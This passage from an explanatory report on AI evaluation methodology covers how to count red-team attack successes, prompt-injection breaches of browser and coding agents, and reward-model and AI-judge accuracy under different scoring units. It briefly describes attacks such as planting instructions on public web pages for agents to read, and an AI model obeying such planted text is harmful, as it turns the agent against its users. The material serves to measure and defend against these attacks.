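| Gray Swan's benchmark | Sets of 100 attempts | 63.0% |

Only the three benchmark rows differ purely in how many attempts the attacker gets. The other tests also involve different attacks, tasks and safeguards.

### Campaigns and clean results

Contestants and automated attackers learn from their failures, so their attempts aren't independent. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that the unit should then be the campaign. An expert who sends 100 prompts, adjusting each one based on the last, has run one trial. A second independent trial requires starting again with a different person or random seed and carrying nothing over.

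This matters most when the attacker fails. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, so a failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If an unsafe model gives a harmful response to one prompt in 1,000 and a safe model to one in 2,000, a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 harmless responses to provide as much evidence.

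But suppose the campaign also breaks 85% of safe models. One failure then reduces the odds by only a third, because the attacker usually succeeds against either kind. Kaur concludes that the success rate on unsafe models isn't enough to interpret a failed attack. A laboratory also needs the campaign's success rate on models with an acceptable level of risk, which is harder to measure.

By Kaur's standard, the 8,000 attempts in Anthropic's coding test count as at most 40 trials, one for each scenario. The count may be lower because the same automated attacker made all the attempts after training on those scenarios.

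Prompts and responses can be just as easy to confuse. Kaur discusses Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that four of 328 prompts produced a response that a judge rated as more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% interval from 0.3% to 3.1%. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. The four prompts must have produced between four and 20 of them, so the rate per response was between 0.2% and 1.2%. Kaur considers the rate per response more relevant to deployment because users receive responses.

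A model that produces no harmful responses in a test may still produce some in use. If n independent trials are all clean, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. For a clean result on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts, the bound is 0.57%. Such a result is good evidence against common failures but weak evidence against rare ones. A model that fails on 1% of such prompts would have only a 0.5% chance of passing all 520, whereas one that fails on 0.1% would have a 59% chance.

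These figures assume that the 520 prompts are independent. Kaur observes that benchmark authors usually write prompts from a modest number of templates, with many paraphrases. If AdvBench consisted of groups of 25 related prompts with an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the design effect would be 3.4. Under the beta-binomial model, the upper bound after a clean result would be about 1.2%, twice the original. (Putting the effective sample size of 153 into the simple formula gives 1.9%, which is too high. Kaur warns that this shortcut is only approximate.)

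Kaur measures how similar AdvBench's prompts are but doesn't count duplicates. By two measures, prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, a similar benchmark, resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled real users' queries. This suggests repetition but doesn't prove it, because harmful requests would probably resemble one another more than ordinary questions do even without duplicates.

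Near-duplicate prompts affect the score as well as its precision. Suppose 26 of 520 prompts are rewordings of one request, and a model complies with all 26 and refuses everything else. The attack success rate is 5% per prompt but 0.2% per distinct request (1 of 495). If the model complies with only one of the 26 wordings, the rate per prompt also falls to 0.2%, although an attacker who tries all of them will still get the harmful answer.

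The choice of unit also matters for Anthropic's best result, in which no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of the 129 browser scenarios with the strongest safeguards, called auto mode. The Decoder covered the result in *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If the scenarios are independent, the upper bound on the share of similar scenarios that an attacker could breach in ten attempts is 2.3%.

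Counting all 1,290 attempts as independent would give an upper bound of 0.23% per attempt. But the outcomes of attempts in the same scenario had a correlation of about 0.5 for Opus 4.8 without safeguards. If the same correlation applied here, the bound would be about 0.8% per attempt. Both bounds cover only attacks like those in the test, and an attacker who studied auto mode and designed new attacks against it might do better. Without safeguards, attackers breached 11 of the 129 scenarios when Opus 5 reasoned first and 15 when it didn't.

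### Which unit answers which question about risk

The rate per response suits questions about ordinary use. If a model gives harmful responses to 0.1% of typical requests, a service that handles a million such requests should produce about 1,000 harmful responses. This calculation works only if the test prompts resemble real traffic, and those in adversarial benchmarks generally don't.

The rate per attempt suits attacks that reach many targets once each. For example, an attacker can plant instructions on a public web page and wait for agents to read it. The expected number of compromised agents is the average success rate multiplied by the number of agents that read such pages, whether or not their failures are correlated. At the rates in the coding test, 10,000 exposures would compromise about 700 agents if all of them ran Opus 4.8, and about 230 if all of them ran Opus 4.7.

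The rate per scenario is appropriate when an attacker has a particular target and several chances to succeed. If that attacker had 200 tries, the same coding test would give no reason to prefer either model. The evaluator should choose a number of attempts that a real attacker could make. Anthropic notes that repeated attempts make detection more likely, so the success rate within 200 attempts may overstate the danger to a system that locks attackers out after five.

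Counting distinct requests or scenarios also helps developers learn how many separate weaknesses they need to fix. A thousand successful attempts may all exploit the same weakness, as the roughly 15 successes against Opus 5 in the screen-and-mouse test may have done.

When a single success is enough to cause the harm, as with the theft of a company's customer database, the campaign is the most relevant unit. Scoring by campaign measures how often a skilled attacker with a realistic budget eventually succeeds. Estimating that rate requires several campaigns by separate teams, and extra attempts by one team cannot replace them.

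## Reward models and AI judges: counting pairs, prompts or votes

Evaluators can count a red team's results by attempt or by scenario. Similarly, they can count a reward model's results by pair or by prompt, because each prompt in the test comes with several responses and every two of them form a pair.

The basic test of a reward model is whether it scores the preferred response in a pair higher than the rejected one. The preference label comes from people, another AI model or an automatic check. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs the reward model gets right, and random guessing would average 50%.

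Pairwise accuracy ignores how far apart the two scores are. Developers usually train reward models so that a difference of d between two scores means the higher-scored response is preferred with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)). A difference of 3 corresponds to 95% and a difference of 0.1 to 52%, but either counts as one correct pair.

### Nine responses, 36 pairs

A person who ranks K responses settles K(K − 1)/2 pairs at once. Four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36.

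OpenAI collected its data this way for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had people rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. They describe the resulting comparisons as very correlated. When they shuffled all the pairs together as separate examples, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, learning the particular examples instead of the general pattern. With nine responses to a prompt, each response appears in eight pairs, so the model was learning from the same text eight times. The researchers solved this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together.

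The overlap between pairs also makes a test less precise than the number of pairs suggests. If someone ranks A above B and B above C, A must also rank above C. If a model scores K responses at random, the variance of the number of correct pairs is K(K − 1)(2K + 5)/72, which is 23 for nine responses. For 36 independent guesses it would be 9. The design effect is therefore about 2.6, so the 36 pairs give about as much precision as 14 independent ones. With a real model, some prompts are also harder than others, which usually lowers the effective number further.

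### Finding the best of four

Best-of-N accuracy counts prompts. The model passes a prompt only if it scores the preferred response above all the others, so this is all-or-nothing scoring over N − 1 pairs. Most of *RewardBench 2* works this way, with one correct response and three incorrect ones per prompt.

A model that scores responses at random has a 25% chance of passing, because each of the four responses is equally likely to get the highest score. To pass, the model must score the preferred response above all three rivals. Each comparison has a 50% chance, but the overall chance isn't 12.5%, because the preferred response has the same score in all three comparisons. If it beats the first rival, its score is probably high, so it has a 2/3 chance of beating the second. If it beats both, it has a 3/4 chance of beating the third. Its chance of beating all three is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 ×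 3/4 = 1/4.

Malik and colleagues chose this format partly because a lower chance baseline leaves more room between guessing and a perfect score. The format also makes scores look worse than on the original RewardBench, which used pairs. *CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 93.8% on the original for the reward model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which scores 75.8% on *RewardBench 2*. A model that gets 6.2% of pairs wrong would fail at most 18.6% of prompts with three such pairs each, so the new format alone could have lowered its score only to 81.4%. More than five points of the 18-point drop must have another cause, most likely harder material.

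*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) reports pairwise and best-of-four accuracy for 24 reward models and judges. For each task, such as explaining armed robbery, Zhou and Li had AI models write four responses in different styles. They then wrote a prompt to suit each style, such as a request for a precise legal definition or for a talk to teenagers. The last column below shows the best-of-four score a model would get if its three comparisons were independent.

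| Reward model or judge | Pairs correct | Best of four found | If comparisons were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 49.2% | 34% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four responses | 69.8% | 49.3% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 55.4% | 31.1% | 17% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 50.0% | 25.2% | 12.5% |

RM-Mistral-7B did no better than guessing, with both scores almost exactly at their chance baselines. The other models scored much higher on prompts than they would have if the comparisons within each prompt were independent.

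The top two models swap places between the columns, but this means little because the gaps are only 0.2 and 0.1 points and the order depends on how the domains are averaged. Both scores weight the four domains equally. Weighting them by size puts Skywork ahead on best-of-four as well, by about 0.4 points.

The same two models differ far more in consistency than in either accuracy score. Zhou and Li reworded each prompt twice and checked whether a model ranked the four responses in the same order for all three wordings. Skywork did so 58% of the time and Qwen3-235B 16%.

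In other tests, the change from pairs to prompts makes a large difference to the ranking. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RMB*, tested models on pairs and on lists in which one response had to beat at least two others. These are some of their results for prompts that try to elicit harmful answers:

| Reward model or judge | Pairs correct | Best response found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.4% | 68.2% |
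| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.4% | 51.8% |
| InternLM2-7B-reward | 71.2% | 56.3% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 66.3% | 49.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 66.1% | 29.9% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores five points higher than InternLM2 on pairs but almost five points lower on lists. Gemini 1.5 Pro and ArmoRM are level on pairs but 20 points apart on lists.

One possible reason is that ArmoRM gives each response a score, whereas Gemini compared two responses at a time. A judge that works in pairs can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If it chose at random in each comparison, it would find the best of four only 12.5% of the time. But this can't be the whole explanation, since Mixtral-8x7B also judged in pairs and scored 67.1% and 49.1%. The researchers also selected the pairs and the lists by different rules, so the two columns aren't based on exactly the same comparisons.

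Zhou and colleagues found that list scores were better than pair scores at predicting how well a reward model picks good responses on other benchmarks. This is a reason to prefer best-of-N accuracy for reward models used to pick responses. The result is unsurprising, since that use also involves choosing the best of several responses.

Both columns measure agreement with an answer key produced by GPT-4, so they measure agreement with people only indirectly. In a sample of 200 pairs, people agreed with the key on 78.0% of those about harmful prompts. GPT-4o's score of 81.4% is higher, so part of its lead may come from judging pairs the way GPT-4 does.

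### Getting the whole ranking right

Exact match is stricter still, because the model must order every pair of responses to a prompt correctly. Wen and colleagues use it in CheemsBench, a Chinese-language test with five responses, and therefore ten pairs, per prompt. A model that scores the five responses at random gets all ten pairs right once in 120 tries, compared with once in 1,024 for ten independent coin flips.

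The results below are for instructions from real users.

| Reward model or judge | Pairs correct | Whole ranking correct |
|---|---|---|
| CheemsRM | 83.2% | 43.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 74.8% | 31.1% |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B | 73.1% | 25.8% |
| GPT-4o | 72.7% | 30.0% |

GPT-4o is slightly behind Skywork-Critic on pairs but 4.2 points ahead on whole rankings, so its errors must fall in fewer prompts. With 1,346 prompts, the standard error of the 4.2-point gap is about 1.7 points if the two models' results are treated as independent, and accounting for the shared prompts would lower it. Scoring whole rankings therefore separates two models that score almost the same on pairs.

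CheemsBench's headline score averages pairwise accuracy and exact match, and RMB's averages pair and list scores. A reader can't tell from either score whether a model's errors are spread across many prompts or concentrated in a few.

### What to do with ties

A reward model sometimes gives both responses in a pair the same score. The evaluator can count the tie as wrong, drop the pair or award half a point.

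In *IsoVRBench*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) show how much this matters for reward models that score AI-generated videos. They paired each video with a worse version, made, for example, by cutting it into six segments and shuffling them. People agreed with the intended preference 96% of the time. The half-point scores below are calculated from the published accuracy and tie rates.

| Reward model | Pairs tied | Ties count as wrong | Ties dropped | Ties earn half |
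|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoReward | under 1% | 73.3% | 73.6% | about 73.5% |
| PickScore | under 1% | 69.7% | 69.7% | about 69.7% |
| VisionReward | 21% | 58.0% | 71.3% | about 68.5% |
| VideoScore2 | 27% | 47.9% | 64.8% | about 61.4% |
| LiFT | 61% | 19.5% | 50.7% | about 50% |

Among the nine reward models tested, VisionReward ranks seventh if ties count as wrong and second if the evaluator drops them. It would rank sixth if each tie earned half a point.

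Dropping ties helps VisionReward because it excludes pairs that are hard for the model. On shuffled videos, it tied on about 42% of pairs and got fewer than half of the rest right. On videos made with too few processing steps, it tied on only about 4% and got 83% of the rest right. The 71.3% figure weights the eight kinds of fault equally. Pooling all the untied pairs would give about 73%, roughly level with VideoReward, because the hard kinds would then count for less.

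Ties are common when a model gives few different scores. PickScore and VideoReward each gave about 15,000 different scores and rarely tied. LiFT gave only ten, and 40% of the videos got the same one. A judge can avoid most ties by reporting an average instead of a single digit. Li and colleagues asked general AI models for a digit from 0 to 9 and averaged the ten digits, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. When they used only the digit the model wrote, Qwen3-VL tied on about half of a sample of pairs.

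Counting ties as wrong can push a score far below chance, as with the judges of agents' work described earlier. In RMGAP, which uses that rule, Llama-3.1-8B rated each response from 1 to 10. It got 30.0% of pairs right and identified the best of four responses 9.6% of the time. If it did at least as well as guessing when its two ratings differed, it must have given both responses the same rating in at least 40% of pairs.

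Li and colleagues count ties as wrong because people can see the difference between the videos. That reasoning doesn't apply when two responses are equally good. For CheemsBench, Wen and colleagues had different annotators compare overlapping sets of three responses, and sometimes their preferences formed a circle. The researchers treated the responses in a circle as tied and left those pairs out of the test, so it has about seven comparisons per prompt instead of ten.

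*RewardBench 2* tests how reward models score equally good answers, using questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Part of the score requires the model to score every correct answer above every incorrect one. The other part requires the gap between correct and incorrect answers to be larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scored correct answers. A model that gives "red" 9, "green" 6 and "brown" 5.5 meets the first requirement but not the second, because the gap between its two correct answers is larger than the gap between correct and incorrect answers.

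*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential comparison of AI judges with people, reported agreement both with and without ties. It introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. On the first part, GPT-4 agreed with human voters 66% of the time when ties counted as a possible verdict, and 85% of the time when the researchers kept only votes with a clear winner. Two people agreed 63% and 81% of the time, so GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more than people agreed with one another under both rules. Excluding ties raised GPT-4's agreement by 19 percentage points, to the better-known 85%. Part of that rise is due to chance, since random agreement is 33% with three possible verdicts and 50% with two.

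### Judging each pair in both orders

AI judges that read two responses together often favour whichever comes first. Evaluators can check for this by asking twice, with the responses in opposite orders, and accepting a preference only if the two verdicts agree. How this check changes the score depends on why the judge makes mistakes. In the examples below, the test that asks only once puts the better response first in half of the comparisons.

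| Judge | One order: right | Both orders: right | Both orders: wrong | Verdicts conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first response | 50% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Flips a coin each time | 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Recognizes the better response in 60% of pairs, otherwise picks the first | 80% | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| Has an independent 80% chance of being right each time | 80% | 64% | 4% | 32% |

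The last two judges are equally accurate when they see each pair once. If the evaluator counts conflicting verdicts as wrong, they score 60% and 64%. Dropping the conflicts instead raises the scores to 100% and 94% and reverses their order. Requiring consistency therefore creates a new kind of tie, and the evaluator has to choose how to score it.

Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers in both orders and counted conflicting verdicts as ties. When the two answers were similar, GPT-4 chose the same one in both orders only 65% of the time.

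Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, apply the same check to a judge that writes criteria for each pair, and they record conflicting verdicts as "Same". With Qwen3-235B as the judge, their system scored 90.7% on *RewardBench 2*, compared with 84.1% for the best model in the original paper. A version that scored each response separately got 86.1%. Comparing responses side by side apparently helped the judge, but comparing every pair among four responses in both orders takes 12 requests, while scoring each response once takes four.

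### Ten ratings from one judge

Evaluators often ask an AI judge the same question several times and take the average or the majority verdict. This removes errors that vary from one reply to the next, but not errors that the judge makes every time.

Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured how much information repeated ratings add. They used VerifyBench, where the judge decides whether an answer to a reasoning question matches a reference answer. Seven open models rated each of 150 answers ten times under each of three sets of instructions. The intraclass correlation between ratings of the same answer ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. The 1,500 ratings a judge gave under one set of instructions were therefore equivalent to about 160 to 270 independent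 ratings.

Repeated ratings add very little here. Even for the least consistent judge under the standard instructions, any number of them would be worth less than two independent ratings. The correlation between repeated ratings showed no clear link to model size.

The researchers also simulated a judge that wrongly accepts 15% of bad answers and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones.

| Correlation between ratings | Accuracy of one rating | Accuracy of the majority of ten |
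|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.3% | 99.6% |
| 0.25 | 86.5% | 92.7% |
| 0.5 | 86.4% | 88.5% |
| 0.9 | 86.5% | 86.5% |

At the lowest correlation they measured on VerifyBench, about 0.5, nine extra ratings would buy this judge two percentage points.

A consistent judge can also seem more accurate than it is. Some statistical methods estimate a judge's error rate without human labels, from how often its ratings of the same answer disagree. Zhang and Martinez tested one such method, which assumes that the ratings are independent, in 42 settings, half of them on a harder version of VerifyBench. Because the method treated agreement between repeated ratings as evidence of accuracy, none of its 95% intervals for the share of bad answers that the judge accepted contained the value calculated from human labels.

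Allowing for correlation raised the number of settings where the intervals covered the true value to 19 of 21 on the standard version, but the intervals then averaged 53 percentage points wide. On the harder version, they still covered the true value in only 12 of 21. The failures were mostly in settings where the judge accepted bad answers at least as often as good ones, which can't be detected from agreement between the judge's own ratings.

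### Nine judges, about two votes

Using different models as judges should help more, because they may make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from seven developers. One test used MNLI, where the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, with the majority view of 100 people as the answer key. Another used 1,000 response pairs from the original RewardBench.

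| | MNLI | RewardBench pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between judges' errors | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Effective number of votes | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Accuracy of the panel's majority | 72.0% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 95.5% |
| Predicted accuracy of nine independent judges | 94.0% | 99.5% |

At these correlations, a panel of any size would be worth fewer than three independent votes. Unanimity is also weaker evidence than it seems. All nine judges gave the same answer to 319 of the 1,000 MNLI questions, and 29 of those answers were wrong. Kohli calculates that independent judges would almost never be unanimously wrong.

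Judges from different developers still made correlated errors. On MNLI, the correlation averaged 0.39 for models from different developers and was about 0.44 for two models from the same developer. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated.

The best single judge is a hard baseline for the panel to beat, because Kohli identified it from the same answers used to score the panel. An evaluator without an answer key wouldn't know which judge to choose, and a panel protects against choosing a bad one. Two effective votes are also more than most models on VerifyBench provided in ten repeats, though the tasks differ.

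Some of the correlation must come from questions that are hard for every model. To estimate how much, Kohli grouped the MNLI questions by how much people disagreed about them. Difficulty measured this way explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges, or 13.5% with finer groups. Shared difficulty may explain more than this, because human disagreement is an imperfect measure of what AI models find hard.

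### When votes are nearly independent

Human votes on Chatbot Arena have almost none of this clustering by prompt. Users of the site write their own prompts, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Few prompts appear more than once, so most clusters contain a single vote. The design effect for a cluster of one is 1, however strongly votes on the same prompt would correlate.

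Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, confirmed this by calculating ordinary standard errors and standard errors clustered by prompt for pairs of models with at least 200 votes. The median ratio of the two variances was 1.000, and 99% of the ratios were below 1.001. Treating these votes as independent is therefore reasonable as far as prompts are concerned, but clustering by prompt wouldn't detect other links between votes, such as one user voting many times with the same tastes.

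Many models on Chatbot Arena are close to equal, which limits its precision. Lee dropped ties and calculated that a test needs about 1,050 votes to have a 90% chance of detecting that people prefer one model 55% of the time. If all the votes shared a correlation of even 0.001, the effective sample size could never reach 1,000, so no number of votes would give the test that chance.

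## Choosing and reporting the scoring unit

An evaluator should first decide what claim the score has to support, then count whatever that claim is about. Four common claims need different units:

| Claim | Scoring unit | Combining rule |
|---|---|---|
| The system finishes the work | Task | Every required check must pass |
| Users rarely receive a harmful or false response | Response | Average over typical prompts |
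| A persistent attacker will fail | Scenario | Any success within a stated number of attempts |
| The system is weak at a particular skill | Item | Separate average for each skill |

Some claims need scores in more than one unit. A company that calls its agent safe to deploy is making claims about both ordinary users and attackers, so it needs a rate per response for ordinary users and a rate per scenario for attackers.

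Item scores are most useful for finding out why a model fails. NIST tested models on two sets of questions, one about small tables of data and one about whether arguments are logically valid. The models averaged about 83% on both. Success varied more from question to question on the table set, but repeated answers to the same question were more consistent. A developer might therefore look for the table questions that models keep getting wrong. For the logic questions, asking several times and taking the majority answer might help more.

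*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. About 61% of the benchmarks tested an ability made up of several others. The paper recommends measuring each component separately, but accepts that a combined score can be useful when no single measure is adequate.

### What merging loses and splitting adds

Converting partial-credit scores to pass or fail can make small differences harder to detect. Suppose one model's partial-credit scores range evenly from 0% to 98% and another's from 2% to 100%, so the second is two points better on average. If the pass mark is 50%, the gap in pass rates is also about two points, but the variance is three times as large. If results are independent, an evaluator would need about 3,100 tasks per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap in partial credit, and about 9,400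 to have the same chance of detecting the gap in pass rates.

All-or-nothing scoring can also widen the gap between models, as it did on the business-school cases, so merging doesn't always make them harder to tell apart. But merging always discards detail that a reader can't recover from the merged score.

Splitting one verdict into several can create false precision, because it adds items without adding evidence. Kaur bases this point on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which implies that relabelling or regrouping a result cannot add information about the model.

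Asking the judge a finer question, by contrast, produces new data. Kaur's example is a stricter judge that also flags borderline responses. This gives more events to count, so a test of the same size can support a stronger conclusion. However, that conclusion covers borderline responses as well as clearly harmful ones.

Evaluators can avoid most of this trade-off by recording verdicts on the smallest items, choosing a headline score that matches the claim, and clustering the standard errors.

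### Testing a conclusion under three units

A simple sensitivity check is to recompute the result under several units and see whether the conclusion changes. In the invented data below, two models each prepare 50 client files, with three documents per file and four checks per document, for a total of 150 documents and 600 checks per model.

| Number of files | Model X's failures in each file | Model Y's failures in each file |
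|---|---|---|
| 20 | None | None |
| 15 | One check in one document | None |
| 10 | None | All four checks in one document |
| 5 | One check in each of the three documents | All four checks in one document |

The 95% intervals in the next table come from the difference between the two models on each file, so they account for clustering by file.

| Scoring unit (invented data) | Model X | Model Y | Gap | 95% interval |
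|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks passed | 95% | 90% | X ahead by 5 points | X ahead by 1 to 9 |
| Documents with every check passed | 80% | 90% | Y ahead by 10 points | Y ahead by 2 to 18 |
| Files with every check passed | 60% | 70% | Y ahead by 10 points | from X ahead by 9 to Y ahead by 29 |

X has a statistically significant lead when scored by check, Y has one when scored by document, and the result by file is inconclusive. X fails 30 checks, each in a different document, while Y fails 60 checks in only 15 documents.

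This check supports the claim that Y produces more documents needing no correction, but not the broader claim that one model is simply better. The narrower claim would be enough for a firm that delivers documents one at a time. A firm that delivers whole files would need a larger test. If Y's true lead on files were 10 points, the test would need about 385 files to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

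The example also shows why evaluators should name their main unit before they see the results. Otherwise X's developer could publish the score for checks and Y's developer the score for documents, and each could truthfully report a significant lead.

### What a reader needs in order to recompute a score

For model Y's score of 90% on documents, the evaluator would need to state the following:

| What to state | Model Y's score on documents |
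|---|---|
| Unit and count of the numerator | 135 documents with every check passed |
| Unit and count of the denominator | 150 documents assigned |
| Items per group | Four checks per document, three documents per file |
| Combining rule | A document passes only if all four checks pass |
| Weights | Every document counts equally |
| Ties and missing answers | Ties can't occur, and an unfinished document counts as failed |
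| Number of clusters | 50 files |
| Item-level data | All 600 verdicts, labelled by document and file |

The rule for missing answers can change the score considerably. If a software fault had caused ten of Y's 15 failures, dropping those documents would raise its score from 90% to 96%.

Without the item-level verdicts, a reader would know that Y failed 15 documents but not how many files they were in. The number of files could be anywhere from five to 15, which would put Y's score on whole files between 70% and 90%. The reader also couldn't calculate the clustered 95% interval for the document score, which runs from 86% to 94%.

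### Three sets of recommendations

Miller, Kaur, and Chouldechova and colleagues ask for different information because they are concerned with different errors. Miller wants to know whether a gap between models could be due to chance. Chouldechova and colleagues want to know whether two attack success rates measure the same thing, and Kaur wants to know how much a test with no harmful responses proves.

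| | Miller | Chouldechova and colleagues | Kaur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Number of questions and clusters | Exact definition of the quantity that each rate estimates | Trial unit, with events and trials counted in that unit |
| Precision | Standard errors, and intervals for paired differences | No specific format | Upper bound on the harm rate, with and without clustering |
| Judge errors | Not covered | Judge performance for each system and, where relevant, each attack | No separate entry |
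| Choice of prompts | Not covered | Evidence that complying with each prompt would be harmful | Distance from the prompts expected in use |

Miller suggests printing the standard error in parentheses under each score. A reader can then compare two models from separate reports, even if the evaluators used different random subsets of the questions. Miller also asks for a second table with the paired differences and the correlation between the models' scores.

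A comparison between models can mislead, even with narrow confidence intervals, if the judge is wrong more often about one model than another. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a test in which a rule-based judge put an attack's success rate at 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An AI judge put the rates at 64% and 36%, reversing the order.

The prompts can also be unsuitable. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from another study. They judged that complying with only one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. They also found that papers often define attack success ambiguously and omit the calculation from their published code. Later researchers often can't correct such problems unless the original team kept very detailed logs.

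Kaur's template is the most demanding, with 22 entries to complete for each model and each category of harm. Kaur argues that laboratories already have the necessary data, which is true of simple entries such as the number of responses per prompt. But the template also requires the test's success rates on unsafe and acceptable models. Kaur acknowledges that almost no laboratory reports even the rate for unsafe models, so some laboratories would have to run new experiments.

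### Current practice and official guidance

Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the 445 benchmark papers they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About 41% scored answers only by exact match, and 21% allowed partial credit in at least some of their scoring.

The review covers papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review and any improvement since. The 16% is approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement across all questions averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

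Error bars have since become more common, but readers often can't tell what they mean. Ian Arawjo, in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, gives several examples. The data company Scale AI publishes scores with a plus-or-minus figure that its leaderboard calls only a "range". The research group Epoch AI labels its bars as standard errors in only two views of its data. Arawjo found clearly labelled 95% intervals only in plots from the evaluation group METR.

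Arawjo also criticises a label on recent Anthropic results that describes the error bars as coming from bootstrap sampling within problems but doesn't specify whether they show standard errors or confidence intervals. The label also leaves the scoring unit unclear. If Anthropic resampled only the answers to each problem, the bars show uncertainty about performance on those problems and would be too narrow for a claim about similar problems in general.

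An error bar of one standard error either side is about half as wide as a 95% interval. When two such bars just touch, the p-value for the gap between the scores is about 0.16 if the scores are independent and equally precise. When two 95% intervals just touch, it is about 0.006. Readers who use overlap as a test will therefore be too confident that the gap is real with standard-error bars and too cautious with 95% intervals. Reporting an interval for the gap itself, as Miller recommends, avoids both mistakes.

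Safety reports often omit the basic counts. Kaur reviewed nine public documents about leading models and found only one result that gave both the exact numerator and denominator for a rate of harmful behaviour. None gave the information needed to account for clustering.

Official bodies began to address these problems in 2026. In January, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on draft voluntary practices, including some for analysing and reporting results. In February, NIST released statistical guidance, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which encourages evaluators to state which kind of accuracy they are estimating and their statistical assumptions.

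The most direct official advice on scoring units is in *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government institutes in nine countries and the European Union. *Best Practice* warns that the rule for combining repeated attempts affects what a test measures. It asks evaluators to document that rule and choose statistics that suit their purpose, such as the mean for typical performance and worst-case figures for risk. It also asks them to report uncertainty and keep full logs, though not necessarily to publish the logs.

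This guidance covers only automated tests, mostly of capabilities. It excludes red-teaming and tests of agents, where the number of attempts and steps makes the choice of unit especially important.

### Readers who need one number

One objection to fuller reporting is that many readers need a single number. A manager choosing among six models may not have time to study eight facts about each score, and a long table could hide the result that matters.

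Evaluators can report these details and still publish a headline. For the invented test, the headline could read "90% of documents passed every check (95% interval 86% to 94%, 50 files)". Bean and colleagues suggest putting their checklist in an appendix and explaining any skipped items. Readers can stop at the headline, and specialists can check whether the details support the claim.

The burden on evaluators is harder to dismiss. Publishing test questions takes work and also lets developers train models on them, which can inflate later scores. Evaluators can reduce that risk by withholding the questions and publishing only the verdicts, with anonymous labels for each item and cluster. Readers could then recompute the scores and standard errors, but not check whether the questions were suitable or the verdicts correct.
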